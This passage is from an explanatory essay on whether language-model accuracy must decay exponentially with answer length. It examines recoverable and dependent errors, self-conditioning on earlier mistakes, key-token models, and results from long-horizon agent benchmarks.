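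This is a worst-case guarantee, since the constant factor must hold for every partial text. A trained checker is more likely to be accurate on average than on every partial text. Under an average-case condition, Rohatgi and colleagues prove only a limit on how far VGB's probability for most of the right texts can fall below what it should be. With $H = 100$, scores off by a factor of two on average, and an exception for 10% of texts, the bound allows that probability to be 192,000 times too small. Further sampling and selection can then recover good outputs, but this takes more computation.

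Small experiments fit the theory. With a trained checker on the task with a, b and c, VGB stayed closer to the right distribution than generation without deletion, and its advantage grew with length. When a language model with half a billion parameters wrote test cases for Python functions, the error in the distribution of test-case lengths was 70 (standard error 8) with VGB and 92 (standard error 7) without deletion. To save time, the implementation stops at the first finished text. The theorem doesn't allow for this, and it may bias the results.

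Deletion can't help with faults that neither the checker nor the final test detects. In the earlier token process, inspecting after every tenth token left an average of 5.5 wrong tokens in 1,000. If each inspection independently misses an error 20% of the time, the average rises only to about 8, because a later inspection usually catches it. If instead 20% of errors are of a kind the checker never detects, the average is nearly 100, because those errors persist as they would without a checker.

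## The claim that accuracy must decay exponentially with length

Without a sensor or a checker to correct it, a language model has only its own text to continue from. A well-known argument concludes that long answers must therefore fail. If each token is wrong with probability $\varepsilon$, an answer of $H$ tokens is entirely right with probability

$$(1 - \varepsilon)^H,$$

which falls exponentially towards zero as the answer gets longer. With an error rate of 0.01, the probability is 0.37 for 100 tokens and 0.00004 for 1,000.

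The argument's best-known advocate is Yann LeCun. One of his slides for a March 2023 debate at New York University was titled "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed" (LLM stands for large language model). Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, says the argument's most-cited statement is in a paper LeCun published in 2022. *Why We Need World Models for AGI* (2026) still uses the argument as a reason to prefer systems that keep an estimate of the world's state and correct it from observations.

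The same formula can also support optimism. Sinha and colleagues use it to find the length at which the chance of success falls to 50%, about $0.69/\varepsilon$. That length is 69 steps at 99% accuracy per step and 693 at 99.9%, so a gain of less than one percentage point on a short test makes tasks ten times as long feasible. The formula sets a fixed limit on length only if something stops $\varepsilon$ from falling. Training on longer sequences can reduce the error per token, which is how the log-loss bound can be independent of the horizon.

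The formula rests on four premises:

- Every token must be right for the answer to count.
- The error rate is the same at every token.
- Errors are independent of each other.
- Nothing can repair an error.

### Errors that can be repaired

Miranda proposes testing the formula against a process that moves between being on track and off track, but reports no data. This is the token process from the earlier sections. Suppose it leaves the track with probability $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and returns with probability $r = 0.2$ at each token. If $p_t$ is the probability of being on track after $t$ tokens, then

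$$p_{t+1} = (1 - \varepsilon)\,p_t + r\,(1 - p_t).$$

Starting on track, the solution is

$$p_t = \frac{r}{r + \varepsilon} + \frac{\varepsilon}{r + \varepsilon}\,(1 - \varepsilon - r)^t.$$

The last term shrinks by a factor of 0.79 at each token and is negligible after about 20. The probability settles at $0.2/0.21 \approx 0.95$, while the chance of having made no error keeps falling:

| Tokens | No error so far | On track at the last token |
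|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.96 |
| 100 | 0.37 | 0.95 |
| 1,000 | 0.00004 | 0.95 |

The chance of no error is the right measure when a single mistake spoils the result, as in copying a cryptographic key or taking a series of irreversible actions. When only the final state counts, as when an agent can edit a program any number of times before anyone runs the tests, the right measure is the chance of being on track.

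Many tasks allow recovery from most errors, but not from all of them. If one error in 20 is irreparable and the process recovers from the others as before, exponential decay returns, at a rate of about 0.0005 per step. The chance of avoiding an irreparable error is about 0.62 over 1,000 steps and below 0.01 over 10,000. Over a long run, the rate of irreparable errors therefore matters more than the total error rate.

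*ReflectPO* (2026) reports that a small model, Qwen3-8B, recovered from 18.74% of its erroneous steps in two tests of agents that use tools. Another model, GPT-5.6 Terra, read the runs, marked the errors and judged whether the agent later recovered from them. This figure is the share of errors from which the agent ever recovered, whereas $r$ is the chance of recovery at each step. With $r = 0.2$, the process would repair 99% of its errors within 20 steps, but this agent never recovered from about four in five. Some of those errors may have been harmless, so the figure doesn't give the rate of fatal ones.

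Models that write out their reasoning before they answer may recover from failures more often than ordinary instruction-following models. In *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026), the reasoning models recovered from detected failures at two to three times the rate of the others on benchmarks that reward step-by-step computation. They recovered less often than the others on LogiQA2, which the paper describes as a pattern-matching task.

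### Errors that depend on each other

An error rate of 0.01 at each of 100 tokens does not determine how often the whole answer is right. If a model gets every token wrong on one prompt in 100 and makes no errors on the rest, 99% of its answers are fully correct, whereas if it makes exactly one error in every answer, at a random position, no answer is fully correct. The formula's 0.37 lies between these extremes.

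The formula underestimates accuracy when prompts differ in difficulty. Suppose a model makes no errors on half of all prompts and has a per-token error rate of 0.02 on the rest. Its average error rate is 0.01, but 57% of its 100-token answers contain no errors, and that share does not fall below half at any length.

The chain rule gives an exact formula that does not assume independence:

$$P(\text{no error}) = \prod_{t=1}^{H} (1 - \varepsilon_t),$$

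where $\varepsilon_t$ is the probability of an error at step $t$ if all earlier steps were right. The decay is exponential if $\varepsilon_t$ stays constant, and at least that fast if it never drops below some positive level. If it falls quickly enough, the decay can be very slow. With $\varepsilon_t = 0.01/t$, for example, the chance of a perfect answer is still 0.91 after 10,000 steps.

The product contains only error rates after correct histories. If one error makes later errors more likely, the chance of a perfect answer does not fall, because the answer was already imperfect. Suppose the error rate is 0.01 until the first mistake and 0.05 afterwards. The chance of a perfect answer over 100 steps is still 0.37. The average error rate over the run is about 0.025, and using that average in LeCun's formula would give only 0.08. This dependence matters more for tasks that tolerate some mistakes,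 since mistakes become more frequent and recovery may become harder.

*When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) describes the effect with a recurrence in which each past error raises the current error rate. If the rate starts at $q$ and the strength of the effect is $c$, the rate reaches about $q(1 + c)^{t-1}$ at step $t$. With $q = 0.01$ and $c = 0.02$, the error rate is about 7% at step 100. The paper presents this as a qualitative approximation and does not fit it to data.

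In arithmetic, a model's accuracy on one digit can depend on the digits before it. In *Language Models Do Hard Arithmetic Tasks Easily* (2024), models predicted the last digit of an answer more accurately when they were given the correct earlier digits than when they had to generate them. How far this dependence reaches varies by task. Majumdar derives an upper bound on accumulated error when tokens depend mostly on their neighbours, and a lower bound when they depend on distant tokens.

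### Mistakes in the model's own history

Sinha and colleagues' running-total task, described at the start, supplies the plan and the knowledge, so the model only has to carry out the steps. They tested Qwen3 and Gemma3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, without letting them reason before answering. All except the smallest were nearly perfect on the first turn, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. A constant error rate would have to be at least 4.5% per turn to produce this, which is inconsistent with nearly perfect accuracy on the first turn. Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the runs continued.

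The test with inserted errors shows that the growing length of the context and the mistakes in it both contribute to the fall in accuracy. Even with a correct history, accuracy at turn 100 was lower than at the start, although this loss shrank as models got larger. Wrong answers in the history lowered accuracy further, an effect Sinha and colleagues call self-conditioning, and larger models were no less susceptible to it. By the chain rule, only the loss that occurs with a correct history reduces the chance of a perfect run.

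The Qwen3 models that stayed accurate despite a wrong history had been trained to reason before answering. Prompting other models to reason step by step did not remove the effect of a wrong history. The trained models' reasoning did not refer back to their earlier answers, which may explain why those answers did no harm. In line with this, removing old turns from the context helped Gemma3-12B, a model without such training. That remedy suits this task because the latest total contains everything needed for the next one. Asking models to recheck their totals gave mixed results, partly because rechecking used up context and introduced new errors.

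The evidence that reasoning removes self-conditioning comes from one family of models on one simple task. Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Drag*, evaluated 11 models on eight reasoning tasks with failed attempts in the context. Performance dropped by 10–20%, and the new attempts tended to repeat the structure of the old errors. Neither outside feedback nor successful self-verification eliminated the effect. Reasoning may therefore give less protection to a model retrying a problem with its failed attempt in view than to one doing a fresh calculation each turn.

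Serval (2026), in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, shows that error rates can also differ between parts of the same task. Qwen3-8B, with reasoning turned off, kept a ledger for 400 steps. It had to number each record, process its contents and recognise any record it had already seen. Over 20 runs on one machine, the results were:

| Part of the task | Errors |
|---|---|
| Numbering the records | None in 8,000 steps |
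| Processing the current record | 0.4–0.5% per step, in early and late parts of the run |
| Recognising repeated records | 0.19% per step before step 200, 1.1% after it |

The recognition rates count only steps before a run's first recognition error. Part of the rise comes from the design, because a record cannot reappear after a gap of 150 or 300 steps until the run is that long. Among records that reappeared after 5 or 40 steps, the share the model missed did not rise. But false alarms, in which the model reported a new record as a repeat, increased from 1 before step 200 to 39 after it.

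Serval then changed the record number in the model's history, adding 10 to it at around step 100. In all 20 runs, the model continued counting from the wrong number. When each later message began with a reminder of the true number, all 20 runs returned to it within two steps. In terms of the token process, the counter had an error rate close to zero but could not recover without outside help. The low error rate also depended on a clean context, since a block of irrelevant text before each step caused counting errors in every run.

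### A collapse sharper than exponential

Hou, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models*, tested how accuracy changes with length in stronger models, using GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash, Grok 4 and Claude 4 Sonnet without tools. The three tasks were to replace every letter in a string with the next letter of the alphabet, to add two long numbers, and to multiply strings of Pauli operators, symbols from quantum mechanics that combine by fixed rules. Each length had up to 100 problems, and an answer counted only if it was entirely right.

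The tests produced 19 curves, each for one model and one version of a task, and exponential decay failed to fit any of them. Accuracy stayed high for short problems and then collapsed around a length that ranged from 7 to 344 positions. Hou and colleagues describe this with the formula

$$\exp(-\beta H \alpha^{H-1}),$$

where $\beta$ is the initial error rate and $\alpha$ is the factor by which the rate grows with each additional position. Setting $\alpha = 1$ gives exponential decay. Their estimates of $\alpha$ range from 1.003 to 1.10. With $\beta = 0.001$ and $\alpha = 1.02$, the formula compares as follows with a constant error rate that gives the same accuracy at length 100:

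| Length | Constant error rate | Growing error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.70 | 0.88 |
| 100 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| 150 | 0.34 | 0.06 |
| 200 | 0.24 | 0.00003 |

An exponential curve fitted at length 100 underestimates accuracy on shorter answers and greatly overestimates it on longer ones. Three other curves with a sharp drop fitted the data about as well as this formula, so the data don't establish which is right.

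The curves alone don't establish Hou and colleagues' inference that errors at earlier steps affect the error rate of later ones. Only perfect answers count, so once an answer contains a visible mistake, further mistakes can't lower its score. To explain the curves, the error rate after correct steps must rise with length. This could happen even if errors at different positions are independent, because longer problems may be harder at every position. Mistakes in hidden reasoning could also contribute, because the score doesn't count them directly. Hou and colleagues leave the mechanism open.

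Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, argue instead that small inaccuracies in attention, the mechanism by which a transformer draws on earlier tokens, add up until they cross a threshold and produce a wrong token. From this they derive a relation between accuracy and task complexity with two adjustable numbers. It agreed well with the results of Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1 on a variety of repetitive tasks, though not in every case.

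If the error rate were constant, splitting a task into parts would not change accuracy, because two halves that each succeed with probability $(1 - \varepsilon)^{H/2}$ both succeed with probability $(1 - \varepsilon)^H$. Hou and colleagues had models multiply Pauli strings in separate parts and then join the results. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the length at which accuracy fell to one half rose from about 80 to 136 with two parts and 155 with three. Gemini 2.5 Flash gained less because it often made mistakes when joining correct parts, and with two parts it joined them correctly 82% of the time. *LEAD* (2026) likewise finds that working on steps in isolation makes long execution more reliable, and that the shorter context alone does not explain the benefit.

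### How many tokens are decisive

Most tokens in an ordinary text are easy to predict, and a slip in many of them does no harm. Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, therefore replace the single error rate with two. If an answer of $H$ tokens contains $k$ key tokens, they estimate the chance that it is correct as

$$(1 - \varepsilon_{\text{key}})^k\,(1 - \varepsilon_{\text{non}})^{H-k}.$$

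They argue that $k$ grows more slowly than $H$, perhaps stopping at some maximum, and that $\varepsilon_{\text{non}}$ approaches zero as the context grows. Accuracy would then decline more slowly than exponentially, or stop declining.

The share of key tokens is the best-measured part of this argument. Arbuzov and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Fang and colleagues, which found that about 9% of tokens in natural text depended strongly on distant context. If the share stays at 9%, $k$ grows in proportion to $H$, and accuracy still decays exponentially. With $\varepsilon_{\text{key}} = 0.01$ and no other errors, accuracy falls to one half at about 770 tokens instead of 69. At 10,000 tokens, the chance of a correct answer is about 0.0001. If $k$ grew like the square root of $H$ instead, there would be only 100 key tokens and the chance would be 0.37. The conclusion therefore depends on the paper's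 hypothesis about how $k$ grows.

Dependence on distant context is also an imperfect sign of importance. A minus sign may depend only on the previous line of a calculation, but getting it wrong can still ruin the result. Arbuzov and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has measured $k$ and the two error rates together on one benchmark, and that they have not fitted their predicted curves to data.

They also cite the success of majority voting, in which a model answers the same question several times and the most common answer is chosen. They argue that if errors were uniform, repeated attempts would produce many failures and no better consensus. However, voting can work even if LeCun's formula is exactly right. With an error rate of 0.01 over 100 steps, each attempt has a 37% chance of success. If the wrong attempts lead to many different answers, the correct answer will still usually be the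 most common.

*The Architecture of Errors*, the 2026 follow-up by Arbuzov, Mosbacker and colleagues, drops the assumption of independence. It defines each error rate as the chance of getting a decision wrong when the earlier ones were right, as in the chain rule. It also assumes that only some of the key tokens are hard decisions, but that share is again unmeasured. Arbuzov and colleagues accept that reliability remains difficult when the number of hard decisions grows with the length of the task. Such growth seems likely for a long proof or a large program.

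### Newer models and longer tasks

Most of the models in these experiments have since been superseded, and few newer studies measure error step by step. *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs* (Pai and Xian, 2026) does so for gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI. The model had to compute an MD5 hash, a short fingerprint of a text, through 196 tool calls. The tools did the arithmetic, but the model had to copy four large numbers correctly from one call to the next. Any uncorrected slip would make the result wrong, so the relevant figure is the chance of no error.

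With one provider, 21 of the 34 runs that produced a fingerprint got it right. Another 71 sessions produced none, though some of these were development runs that the researchers had aborted. Assuming a constant error rate per call, that rate is about 0.25% if we count only the 34 runs and about 0.8% if we count all 105 sessions. Pai and Xian compare their result with the 14% success rate that the formula predicts at 99% accuracy per call, and conclude that the barrier is not fundamental. Their test shows that the model's error rate can be well below 1%, but it covers only one length, so it can't show whether the decay is exponential.

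The errors were not spread evenly, though. Seven long runs skipped rounds 40 to 47 of the computation, and none of the successful runs did. Success also collapsed when the model's earlier reasoning was missing from its context, but in Sinha and colleagues' task the reasoning models did well without their earlier reasoning because they needed only the visible total.

For newer models, there is also evidence from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. It estimates the length of the tasks a model can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long a skilled person would need. This does not measure error per step, as Serval also notes. Two tasks that each take a person an hour may involve very different numbers of decisions and allow different mistakes to be repaired.

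The same caution applies to *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a test of agents that operate a computer. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 fully completed 20–24% of the tasks that would take a person less than 45 minutes. No model completed more than 10% of those that would take 137 to 163 minutes. On the phone tasks of *APPSim-Bench* (2026), GPT-5 succeeded on 44% of tasks that needed at most five steps, 31% of those that needed six to ten, and 14% of longer ones. Longer tasks may also be harder in other ways, such as requiring the agent to track more information. GPT-5 failed more than half of even the shortest tasks, so length can't account for all of its failures.

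Success can even rise with the number of steps a model may take. In *Odysseys* (2026), a test of web browsing, Claude Opus 4.6 completed 44.5% of tasks perfectly with a limit of 100 steps and 76.5% with a limit of 200. The extra steps gave it time to finish and possibly to correct mistakes. The exponential formula applies to the steps a task requires, each of which is another chance to fail, not to extra steps the limit allows.

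Even the number of required steps can be hard to determine. Huang, Hua and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your Long-Horizon Benchmark Really Deep?*, examined 734 tasks in which an agent types commands into a terminal. They told two models the turn limit for each task and looked for the smallest limit at which either model passed. Of the automatically generated tasks that could be solved, 94% needed at most three turns, because a model can put many commands into one script. The number of turns an agent normally takes depends partly on how it groups commands, so it is a poor choice for $H$.

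Huang and colleagues then built 105 tasks whose later segments depend on the results of earlier ones. None of the six models they tested, which included Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, passed half of these tasks. If a model passes each of six segments 90% of the time after passing the earlier ones, it passes the whole task 53% of the time. By the chain rule, the product of these conditional pass rates always equals the overall pass rate, so a match between them would not be evidence that failures are independent. Because each run ended at the first failed segment, the test can't show whether the model would have noticed and repaired the mistake.
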